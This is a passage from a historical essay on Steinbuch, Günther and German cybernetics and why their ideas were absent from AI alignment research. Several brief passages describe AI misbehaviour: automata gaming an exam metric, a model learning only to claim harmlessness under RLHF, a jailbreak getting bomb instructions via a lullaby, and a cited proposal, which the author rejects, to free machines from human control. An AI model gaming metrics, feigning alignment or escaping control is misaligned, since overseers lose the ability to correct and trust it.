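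Seefried finds the distinction laboured, and what Steinbuch wrote about rationality supports her. He expected that a thought process would ultimately count as rational if a computer could reproduce it, and he recommended that future value systems adopt this kind of rationality. A minister might want to keep a village school open because the village would be sadder without it. By this standard, his reason would not count as rational unless he could put it into a form a computer could use, whereas saving money by closing the school would. The minister would still set the goal, but goals that can be calculated would have an advantage. Anders had already made this objection in his story of the general's computer, and any defence of Steinbuch's cybernetic state needs to answer it.

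The plan also assumes that people who set a goal will notice if the machines achieve it in the wrong way. Suppose a ministry wants as many pupils as possible to pass a multiple-choice examination, and gives the lessons to learning automata like those Steinbuch had described in 1962. The automata learn to teach the children that the longest answer is usually right, and the results improve. If the ministry monitors its schools only through the examination results in an information bank, it may take years to find out that the children have learned a trick.

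### Flechtheim and the study of the future

From 1966 Steinbuch called his work on these questions *Zukunftsforschung*, "futures research". The field had developed in the United States and Western Europe since the late 1950s. Its central idea was that many futures are possible and that people can estimate their likelihood and choose among them. Steinbuch wanted to admit only research that used tested methods, especially mathematics, to reach conclusions that were certain or probable. He thought technical developments were easier to predict than others because they take a lot of time and money and therefore proceed fairly steadily.

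The Berlin political scientist Ossip Flechtheim came to the subject from Marxism and the experience of persecution. He was born near Odessa in 1909, grew up in Germany and joined the Communist Party as a student, but left around the beginning of 1933. The Nazis dismissed him from his legal training because of his Jewish descent and briefly arrested him in 1935. He fled to Geneva and then to the United States, where he proposed "futurology" as a science in an article published at the end of 1945. The atomic bombs had destroyed what remained of his belief that progress was inevitable, but he still wanted to know how history might develop.

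Flechtheim described three possible paths for the world. It could move towards freedom, equality and justice, new wars could destroy civilisation, or a balance could slowly emerge through revolutions and compromises and end in a peaceful world state. He thought the third most likely. His one dated forecast, made in September 1945, wrongly predicted a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union in the second half of the 1950s.

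Heyder presents Flechtheim and Steinbuch as allies, along with the Berlin sociologist Richard Behrendt. All three argued that planners should consider how human communities develop and not just be fascinated by technology. Behrendt thought that people could now either shape their whole living space for the general welfare or destroy it, and that their political abilities lagged dangerously behind their science, technology and armaments. Flechtheim accepted that knowledge could endanger mankind, but he argued that giving up the social sciences would only increase the danger, since nobody could stop technical knowledge from growing. He thought a responsible futurologist had to look for the most rational and humane use of the knowledge, including by finding out how great the risk was.

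Although they were allies, Flechtheim and Steinbuch disagreed about who should steer society. For Flechtheim, being rational had a lot to do with mature people reaching political compromises. Steinbuch at first wanted researchers to observe the future from a distance and leave goals to others. In 1968 he began to call for public discussion of desirable futures and for "concrete, criticisable" utopias. But he added that these had to rest on sober, quantifying analysis, and he wanted far-sighted scientists to run early warning systems for society. Seefried thinks he was trying to adapt to the reforming mood of the time. Steinbuch never quite decided whether he wanted citizens to discuss utopias or to receive warnings.

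### People programmed wrongly

The title *Falsch programmiert* refers to people. Steinbuch wrote that the German problem was "wrongly programmed intelligence". He blamed a way of thinking that had come out of Romanticism and political reaction, which he called the *Hinterwelt*, or "world behind". He argued that it led people to look for meaning beyond the real world and separated mind from body, and therefore thought from action and morality from behaviour. In his account, harmless family men had signed deportation orders as correctly and indifferently as they had once signed delivery notes for children's milk.

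Steinbuch, who had been a member of the Nazi Party, was himself an example of compliance. His explanation is too simple, because many people who believed in an immaterial soul resisted the Nazis, and many hard-headed engineers served them. But the image of the clerk is relevant to the question of control. The clerk is dangerous because he carries out any order he is given, and a perfectly obedient machine would be dangerous for the same reason. Steinbuch applied the lesson to the education of people, and wanted schools to teach logic, semantics and cybernetics so that pupils could act sensibly in situations that nobody could have foreseen.

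Steinbuch made three demands of any future system of values. Its instructions had to serve human life, its statements had to be true to reality, and people had to be able to make it workable over time. He expected hardly anyone to object until somebody tried to make the demands concrete. He saw that intelligent action depends on the values behind it. His own learning automata needed such values too, so he had good reason to ask how an engineer could build these demands into a machine. Neither Heyder's long extracts nor Seefried's account contains a passage in which he asks this.

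Steinbuch also returned in the book to the question of whether machines can be intelligent. He argued that a generation earlier, nobody would have refused to call something intelligent if it solved difficult calculations and translated languages. He answered the objection that a machine gets all its abilities from its maker by saying that people are no different. He saw only a superficial difference between programming an automaton for highly skilled work and training an apprentice. He also argued that if intelligence had to arise without any communication with the outside world, people would not be intelligent either.

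This is a good reply to the objection, but Steinbuch does not seem to have pursued one consequence of the comparison. An apprentice may become better than his master and use what he has learned for purposes the master dislikes. If training an automaton is similar, its maker should not assume it will keep doing what he wants. Steinbuch instead emphasised how computers increase people's own intellectual powers. With computers' speed, memory and better methods of calculation, people could rationally examine many problems they had always considered irrational. He called the computer a catalyst of Enlightenment and suspected that it was changing the thinking of the age more than spaceflight or nuclear technology.

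### Backwardness and the runaway vehicle

Steinbuch's most persistent fear was that West Germany would fall behind. He complained that German society had treated technology with grotesque contempt and regarded it as a demon, while American universities and research institutes had money to spare. He warned that societies that contributed too little to technical progress would become poorer and lose their political influence. He probably made this sound more inevitable than it is, since a country can also live well by using what others have invented.

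Steinbuch also feared a loss of control. He compared scientific and technical progress to a vehicle racing forward at increasing speed, for the time being "without any control", and gave the military use of nuclear energy as an example. He attributed the acceleration to the growing share of people working in development and to technical aids, above all the computer, that were making research more efficient. The second cause creates a feedback loop, because better computers speed up research, including research on computers. This loop reinforces the change that started it, unlike a thermostat's feedback, which counteracts a change in temperature.

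Seefried reads the warning partly as a tactic, with Steinbuch dramatizing the danger to get attention and then offering cybernetics as the solution. She also finds real insecurity behind it, in a man who had lived through the collapse of 1945 as a soldier and owed his career to technology. Both readings may well be true, but neither settles whether the warning was justified. Steinbuch proposed more computer-aided planning as a remedy. Using a technology to control its own effects isn't absurd, since a car's brakes are also technology. But brakes don't set the car's course, and somebody still has to be able to judge whether the computer's plan is any good.

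In 1968 Steinbuch argued that judgment should be democratic, because if everyone suffers from wrong decisions, everyone has a right to take part in making them. He declared support for democratic socialism and expected that raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication would eventually have to come under social control. Social control would have put the information banks in public hands, but it would not have settled how a parliament could check their contents.

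### From the Social Democrats to the right

Steinbuch moved closer to the Social Democratic Party (SPD) in 1968 and 1969 and spoke at a party conference in Bavaria. At the time, the SPD presented itself as the party of reform, with a particular interest in education and the "second industrial revolution". In 1969 he clashed openly with critical students and with Robert Jungk, a writer and futures researcher who, like Flechtheim, had been persecuted by the Nazis. He left the networks of futures research and publicly withdrew his confidence from the SPD, then approached the Christian Social Union, the conservative party of Bavaria.

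Seefried suggests that Steinbuch may have been disappointed not to become a minister in the new government of 1969. Her other explanation is more convincing. Since the 1960s he had combined enthusiasm for technology with conservative values, and he found the same combination in the Christian Social Union. He probably also lost patience with the new left, because its idea of participation conflicted with his belief that planners could calculate the right answer.

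Sources differ on when Steinbuch turned to the right. Wikipedia's *Karl Steinbuch* dates the start of his move from research to right-wing activism to the late 1960s, when he began supporting the New Right, a current of nationalist intellectuals. The historian Anton F. Guhl places the turn after 1970 in the title of his 2020 article, *Kurskorrekturen eines Technokraten* ("Course Corrections of a Technocrat"), which echoes Steinbuch's *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction", 1973). Guhl's date fits better with Steinbuch's praise of democratic socialism in 1968.

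At first the change did not reduce his public presence. *Programm 2000* (1970) was another bestseller, and its title presents the future as something to be programmed. In 1971 he appeared in a television series on man, technology and the future. Its first episode was about rational planning, according to Archivportal-D's *Drehbücher zur Fernsehreihe "Mensch – Technik – Zukunft"*. His audience was changing, however. Archivportal-D's *Manuskripte 1970/71* lists a lecture for the Burda publishing house and a text for a Bavarian business organisation on the manager's responsibility for the future, both from November 1971.

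He also continued to receive honours. A tribute by Biener lists the Konrad Adenauer Prize for science and the medal of merit of the state of Baden-Württemberg. But although he had once built learning machines, by then he had little new research to show alongside his politics. Seefried dates his loss of contact with research to the mid-1960s, when he did not follow the move from analogue to digital technology. In the subtitle of *Unsere manipulierte Demokratie* (1984), he asked whether we must live with "the left-wing lie".

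### "Maßlos informiert"

Steinbuch had also become less confident about information. In October 1971 he asked in a lecture whether the media demanded too much of the consumer. Schmolke noted in 1974 that Steinbuch had grown more sceptical since *Die informierte Gesellschaft*, and gave figures that help to explain why. The nine regional broadcasters put out twenty years' worth of radio in 1972. The German press agency dpa received between 450,000 and 500,000 words a day and passed on about a tenth of them. The people who selected this material had a good deal of power over what everyone else knew, and Schmolke pointed out that nobody had reliable standards for selecting it fairly.

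Steinbuch's new view is clear from the title of his 1978 book, *Maßlos informiert: Die Enteignung unseres Denkens* ("Informed Beyond Measure: The Expropriation of Our Thinking"). One chapter describes how information confuses our life together, with sections on the destruction of experience and of communication. Another section is headed "Media policy is power policy". Ten years after calling the computer a catalyst of Enlightenment, he wrote about being "at the limits of Enlightenment".

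He also wrote repeatedly about man's "informational inadequacy", saying that man's workshop of thought is "all too small" for an increasingly complex world. People who can no longer take in enough information to understand their own society have lost some control over it, even if no machine is more intelligent than they are. The book has sections on the limits of computers and on computers and politics, but its long chapters on the media and public opinion suggest that Steinbuch mainly feared people who produce, select and distort information.

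Although Steinbuch had predicted automata that would surprise their designers, when he wrote about society he worried about the computer's owners and treated the computer as an instrument that would do what they wanted. Seefried, Heyder and Schmolke do not report machines acting against their users among his fears, and no chapter heading in *Maßlos informiert* mentions them. He may have mentioned such machines somewhere in his many books, but they were not one of his themes. The closest he comes is the image of the runaway vehicle, which stands for technical progress as a whole, driven by people who have not yet learned to steer.

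## What became of these ideas, and why alignment research did not take them up

Steinbuch's most widely used legacy is probably the word *Informatik*. West German universities gave computer science that name when they began teaching it as a separate subject at the end of the 1960s. They may have been influenced as much by the French word *informatique*, which the engineer Philippe Dreyfus coined in 1962, as by Steinbuch. The word does not imply any of his claims about machines and minds, and a student can finish a degree in *Informatik* without hearing of *Automat und Mensch*.

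### The learning matrix among neural networks

American engineers could read about the learning matrix in English while Steinbuch was still looking for a use for it. In 1965 he and Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had also built learning circuits, compared their designs in an American engineering journal. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described in *Nature* a memory with much the same design, a grid in which two crossing lines become connected when signals arrive on both. Such associative memories retrieve a stored item when given part of it, and later writers on them have counted Steinbuch among the forerunners. In the title of a 1995 article, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg called him an unjustly forgotten pioneer of artificial neural systems.

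Hilberg's title is fair about the date of the invention, but the matrix is at best distantly related to the networks behind today's language models. In its simple form, it strengthens a connection whenever a feature and a meaning occur together, even if it would already have given the right answer. Suppose the matrix that learned P and L from ten examples of each is now trained on a hundred more Ls. The connection between the upright stroke and L rises from 10 to 110. A clean P, which has a loop and a stroke, still gives 19 units to the P wire but now gives 110 to the L wire, so the matrix reads it as an L merely because it was trained on so many Ls.

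The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, changes its connections only when it makes a mistake. Once it read the Ls correctly, the other hundred would not change it. Modern networks also learn from their errors, which the training procedure passes back through many layers of connections. Historians of these networks therefore have good reason to give Rosenblatt more space than Steinbuch.

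The engineers who remembered the matrix needed its wiring, which they could use without having an opinion on whether physics explains the mind or whether automata will surpass their designers. Their interest in the circuit therefore did little to maintain interest in the book.

### Günther's readers

Günther found most of his readers among philosophers and sociologists. Vogd and Harth, in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (2023), name Niklas Luhmann and Helmut Schelsky among the people who made him known in Germany. Schelsky was an old friend who had written a book with him in 1937. But according to Vogd and Harth, these readers took up his theory of "polycontexturality" more than his ideas about technology.

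A contexture is roughly the world as it appears from one standpoint, and statements within it are either true or false. A patient feels her toothache, and her dentist sees the inflamed nerve. Each can be right or wrong about what they observe, but neither observes what the other does. Günther held that the world contains many such standpoints and that none includes all the others. In 1952 he had looked for a logic with more than two values to describe a robot's brain, and he later used the same idea to describe relations between several minds.

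This suited Luhmann, who thought that society consists of communications and that people's minds lie outside it. A juror's private doubts become part of a trial only if she voices them. Minds and communication therefore remain separate systems that constantly affect each other, mainly through language. Luhmann called this kind of relation "structural coupling".

In *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, Hippe (2024) studies where computers fit into this theory. Luhmann deliberately left a gap for them in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft*, the last book he published in his lifetime. He called them "trans-classical machines", a term he borrowed from Günther, and suspected that they might come to affect minds and communication in a way of their own, although neither has access to what happens inside the machine. He wanted to know what would happen to society if computers formed their own picture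 of reality and then influenced people with it. He thought that asking whether computers work like minds and could replace or surpass them misstated the problem and probably played it down.

Günther had dismissed the question of superiority too. In the 1963 edition of his book on machine consciousness, he described how passionately Soviet cyberneticists insisted that man is superior to the machine in principle. He replied that nobody would ever be able to decide whether man is superior to a machine with a fully reflexive "consciousness", because the question is wrongly put and, on closer inspection, meaningless.

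The question of machine superiority has a clear meaning only once somebody says what the machine is supposed to be superior at, but this is easy to do. If a machine makes better diagnoses than any doctor, better investments than any banker and better plans than any general staff, people have to decide how much to leave to it, even if the general question makes no sense. Luhmann's question about society would then depend heavily on the answer to the question of superiority, which he set aside.

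Hippe concludes that Luhmann was justified in calling computers trans-classical only if he meant adaptive systems based on machine learning. She argues that, contrary to Luhmann's assumption, such systems do not work entirely without meaning, because they select from a limited range of options. A mail program that has learned to sort letters into "urgent", "private" and "advertising" could have put a letter in a different folder if it had been trained on different examples, but it cannot reject the task of sorting. Hippe calls selection within such limits "proto-contingent".

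Her restriction to learning systems agrees quite well with Günther's 1952 afterword, in which he wrote that existing calculators merely transformed information people had given them. Oddly, though, Steinbuch's learning matrix may have come closer to Günther's second machine on this definition than any other machine West Germans were building around 1960, even though it could do little more than classify patterns and nobody thought it conscious.

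### New editions and a new reading

Günther's book on machine consciousness has stayed in circulation better than *Automat und Mensch*. After the editions of 1957 and 1963, Joachim Paul and Eberhard von Goldammer edited a third for the centenary of his birth, and Klostermann in Frankfurt published a fourth in 2021 with an afterword by the philosopher Peter Trawny. In the 1990s and 2000s the University of Klagenfurt in Austria had a Gotthard Günther research centre, whose members published an introduction to his philosophy of technology under the collective name Kurt Klagenfurt.

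The Moscow philosopher Mikhailovsky (2024), in *"Consciousness of Machines" (1957, 1963) by Gotthard Günter and the New Technocratic Paradigm in Germany*, gives Günther a larger part in the German debate. He argues that most prominent postwar voices, from Friedrich Georg Jünger to Günther Anders and Theodor Adorno, described technology as something that outgrows or dominates people. In his view, the 1963 edition of Günther's book, along with Schelsky's 1961 lecture, moved away from this pessimism towards the technocratic thinking of the 1960s. Günther thought that people build machines in their own image and come to understand themselves by looking at the result. He no longer saw technology as a tool for mastering nature or as compensation for human physical weakness, which was how his former employer Gehlen saw it.

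It is less clear how many people noticed Günther's book. Mikhailovsky calls the second edition a notable event, but he finds that nearly all of the small literature on Günther is about his logic. He counts only two books in German that discuss Günther's views on technology in connection with that logic. Schelsky's lecture set off a dispute about technocracy that lasted into the 1970s. Günther's book seems to have reflected the mood of that dispute more than it influenced it.

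Mikhailovsky is definite that Günther sees no existential threat in technology as such. In Günther's scheme, information forms a third realm between objects and subjectivity. Whatever engineers mechanise belongs to this realm, so mechanisation never reaches self-consciousness.

As an argument for safety this would fail, since a dam that bursts has no designs on anybody's inner life.

### Machines as children

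Vogd and Harth are sociologists at the University of Witten/Herdecke, and their book grew partly out of a project to develop a virtual assistant. While writing it, they used language models such as GPT-4 to test ideas and wording. They take from Günther the principle that nobody can observe another being's subjectivity. Günther wrote in 1957 that we ascribe subjectivity to another person purely by an act of recognition. Vogd and Harth conclude that whether to regard an intelligent machine as conscious is an ethical decision and not a matter of knowledge.

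Vogd and Harth go further than Günther did in 1952, when he thought he had proved that nobody could build a self-conscious robot. They see no obstacle in principle to conscious machines and expect convincing ones before long. They cite a 2023 study by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, which derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and applied them to existing systems. The study concluded that none of the systems was conscious, but found no fundamental technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their use of this study is in tension with the claim that machine consciousness is a matter of attitude. If indicators can count for or against consciousness, even weakly, people who ignore them are making a mistake about the machine as well as choosing how to treat it.

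Vogd and Harth also discuss alignment, which they prefer to call upbringing. Their main example of existing practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the answers they like best and the training rewards the model for producing similar ones. Vogd and Harth ask what a model learns when it is rewarded for saying that it would never harm anyone. It may learn not to harm people, or only never to say that it wants to. Both lessons produce the same sentence, so a trainer who sees only the sentence cannot tell which one the model has learned. Wiener had warned about a purpose that merely resembles the one people want, and here the difference is inside the model, where the trainer has trouble finding it.

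A 2023 paper compares language models to a small child who is willing to learn, has no convictions and does whatever anyone asks. It mentions users who got ChatGPT to give them bomb-making instructions by asking for them as a lullaby. The paper predicts that external restraints such as ChatGPT's will fail sooner or later, and that a learning machine could not, or should not, be kept in check for long. It therefore recommends that engineers try to make one that wants to educate itself morally and keeps correcting itself.

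Vogd and Harth prefer broad attitudes to strict rules. A medical robot might have orders to do everything possible for a patient and never to exceed a budget. When the two conflict, a robot that follows them rigidly gets stuck, whereas a good doctor spends less on one case to have more for another. They find suitable attitudes in GATO, a framework from a group around David Shapiro, under which AI systems should reduce suffering and increase prosperity and understanding in the universe.

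These goals require the doctor's judgement as much as the rules do. A painful experiment on animals may increase both understanding and suffering, and a machine could reduce suffering to zero by removing everyone who can suffer. Vogd and Harth would presumably answer that a well brought-up machine would see that this is absurd, but they do not explain how an engineer would produce such good sense through upbringing or check that it was there. Parents have a great advantage because a child inherits a capacity for sympathy, remains weaker than its parents for more than a decade and thinks at about their speed. A machine may have none of these properties.

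The book ends with the more radical proposal that people should set intelligent machines free as soon as possible and let them escape human control at least in part. Vogd and Harth write that people need not fear the machines if they recognise them as beings in their own right. They worry instead that people will enslave the machines and repeat the crimes of colonialism.

This may be right about cruelty, if machines can suffer, but it is poor advice about safety. Colonised peoples already wanted to govern themselves, and recognition let them do so. Respecting a machine that aims to fill as many container ships as possible does not give it a better aim, and freeing it lets it pursue the old one with fewer interruptions. Elsewhere, in discussing the dangers of a robot with an instinct for self-preservation, the same book says that people may prefer to be able to switch their machines off at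 will. They would find it hard to keep that ability while releasing the machines as fast as they can.

Vogd and Harth also make a smaller, more useful proposal. Since every system's standpoint comes from its training, they want people to consult several systems that have learned in different ways. When the systems disagree, users can see that none of their answers comes from pure reason. This would have improved Steinbuch's informed society, in which a ministry might have had only one information bank and nothing to check it against. The proposal works less well if the systems have all learned from the same texts, since they may then make the same mistake.

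### An unproven absence

In their book, Vogd and Harth, who admire Günther, connect his work with alignment research and cite the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is still unclear whether alignment researchers have drawn on Günther or Steinbuch. To find out, someone would have to check the references of the works that traced or shaped the field, beginning with Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and the surveys of 2025 and 2026. Until then, the two men's absence from the alignment literature is only an impression, and any explanation of it is provisional.

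Even a thorough search of that kind would only count mentions, which are an imperfect measure of influence. A researcher who read Luhmann may have absorbed some of Günther's ideas without knowing it, and a historian may cite Steinbuch in a footnote for completeness without using his work.

Vogd and Harth's chapter on alignment, about sixteen pages in a book devoted to Günther, takes very little from him beyond the general idea of many standpoints. For the classic statement of the problem, they quote Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose put into the machine. They examine Asimov's laws of robotics at length without using the afterword Günther wrote for the German edition of the stories. Both scholars know Günther's work well, so they may have turned to Wiener because they found no statement of the alignment problem as good in Günther.

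### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The phrase "last invention", which Vogd and Harth also use, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965, the year of the third edition of *Automat und Mensch*. His central argument fits into a paragraph:

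1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

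The third step follows from the definition alone, because a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at engineering. The fourth step needs an assumption that Good does not defend, namely that better designers find the next improvement quickly enough. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take less than four years, but if each takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth is finished after 2,046 years. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong, although much slower growth would still put machines ahead of people by his own definition.

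The condition that the machine be docile is the weakest part of the argument as a guide to safety. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it is already honest and willing to help. Good noticed this problem but gave it only half a sentence. His article opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he was not warning against it.

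Steinbuch had most of what this argument requires. He saw no obstacle in principle to a machine as complex as the human nervous system, he expected automata to improve on everything their teachers knew, and in 1968 he observed that computers were speeding up research. But he seems to have lacked Good's second premise. Aumann's and Seefried's accounts of his work mention no passage in which an automaton takes over the design of automata. His creative automaton varies its own program, but an engineer still builds it. He also compared people with automata one ability at a time and never defined a machine that was better at everything. He could therefore keep adding to the list of things machines do better without noticing that engineering belonged on it.

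Günther's argument of 1952, by contrast, implies that Good's process would run backwards, with each generation of machines poorer than its maker. If a designer always needs a richer language than the brain he designs, then human beings, who speak a language of the fourth and highest order, can build a robot that thinks at most in the third. That robot could design one that thinks in the second, which could design one that thinks in the first, where the line would end. The argument is bad, but anyone who accepted it had a reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion.

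The mechanical brain Günther imagined in 1951 also falls short of Good's definition, because it was superior in practically everything except creative vision. If designing a better brain takes creative vision, people would still have to do the design work that Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do.

Good remarked that writers outside science fiction seldom asked how to control such a machine, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Günther had taken it more seriously than almost any other philosopher, but he was still amused by Asimov's story about machines that take over the direction of history.

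### Language and translation

The simplest explanation for a neglect of both men would be that English-speaking researchers could not read them. This is partly convincing for *Automat und Mensch*. A reader of the *Mathematical Gazette* could learn in 1962 that the book existed, but probably needed German to follow its argument. Steinbuch's articles in American journals were about circuits, the part of his work least related to people and machines.

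Günther lived in the United States, worked at a laboratory in Illinois and wrote in English, so language cannot be the whole explanation in his case. But his English article in *Startling Stories* is about how a machine might become conscious, while his discussions of machines that rule people are in his German commentary on Williamson and German afterword to Asimov. An American who knew only the article would have had no reason to connect Günther with loss of control.

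Martin Heidegger's case suggests how much translation can help ideas spread. Many Germans find his German hard to read, and *Being and Time* had no complete English translation until 1962. Ten years later the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's ideas in *What Computers Can't Do*, one of the best-known attacks on AI research. Dreyfus was a gifted interpreter who wanted to use Heidegger in a dispute with engineers at his own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither Steinbuch nor Günther seems to have found such an interpreter among the critics of AI.

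### Cybernetics and artificial intelligence

Another possible reason is that AI researchers turned away from cybernetics. The American mathematician John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later admitted that he chose it partly to escape the association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Over the following decades, many leading researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and they had little use for circuits that learn by strengthening connections.

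This break probably hurt Steinbuch's standing as a pioneer of AI. It explains less about alignment research, because researchers there do cite Wiener, the most famous cyberneticist. Russell quotes Wiener's 1960 warning in *Human Compatible*, and so do many others. If a general prejudice against cybernetics had led alignment researchers to ignore Steinbuch and Günther, we would expect them to have ignored Wiener first.

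In West Germany, the computer scientists who began to organise AI research in the mid-1970s looked mainly to American work. Some of their elders had little respect for the cybernetics of the 1960s, as Friedrich L. Bauer's verdict on the learning matrix suggests. Steinbuch therefore had few successors at home who might have explained his work to colleagues abroad. Günther had little reason to expect any among engineers, since much of his work relies on Hegel, whom few programmers had read. According to Mikhailovsky, he wrote to Schelsky in 1975 that he had remained a philosopher and was not a cyberneticist whom America had activated.

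Good's article reached people working on AI risk through such a chain of readers. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. The first people to work on AI risk knew that essay well, and Bostrom quotes Good's article in *Superintelligence*. Good had also put the main idea into a few sentences that were easy to quote, which helped it spread.

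### Steinbuch's reputation

Steinbuch's turn to the political right may have made some West German academics reluctant to cite him, but it came too late to explain why his ideas about automata did not spread in the 1960s, when he was a celebrated author and, for a time, close to the Social Democrats. His politics are also unlikely to have deterred researchers in California and Oxford, most of whom had probably never heard of his quarrels with students or his book about "the left-wing lie". Dreyfus drew on Heidegger even though Heidegger, like Steinbuch, had been a member of the Nazi Party. Günther, who followed his Jewish wife into exile, had no such past.

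### What the two men did not ask

An explanation based on the content of these ideas fits more of the evidence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a sharp statement of the alignment problem, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine may therefore be brilliant at chemistry and logistics and still have making paper clips as its only final goal.

Günther's arguments, by contrast, largely rule out a machine that reasons perfectly in pursuit of a bad goal. He held in 1951 that people can trust a machine that neither lies nor contradicts itself, and in 1952 that a conscious machine cannot exist without ethical guidelines. If Mikhailovsky is right that Günther saw no existential threat in technology, alignment researchers who read him would have found an opponent. They could have learned from refuting him, but they could not have built on his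 work as they built on Wiener's.

Steinbuch's case is less clear. He described automata that search for the best action in an internal model and judge it by a given scale of values, which is close to how researchers now describe an agent with a goal. A reader who knew Wiener's warning could have asked what such an automaton would do if the scale were wrong. Steinbuch seems to have left the scale to the engineer without pursuing that question.

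The content of Steinbuch's work gives researchers a reason not to build on it, but one might still expect histories of early predictions to mention him. He was a bestselling author and engineer, and he predicted in 1962 that automata would find solutions their designers had never thought of. If such histories leave him out, the more likely reason is that he wrote in German.

Anders is a useful comparison because, unlike Günther and Steinbuch, he came very close to the problem of a wrongly specified goal, in his story of the general's computer. But the book had no English translation for decades. If a search of the alignment literature finds that Anders is missing too, content alone cannot explain the neglect of all three, and the lack of translation must be a larger part of the explanation.
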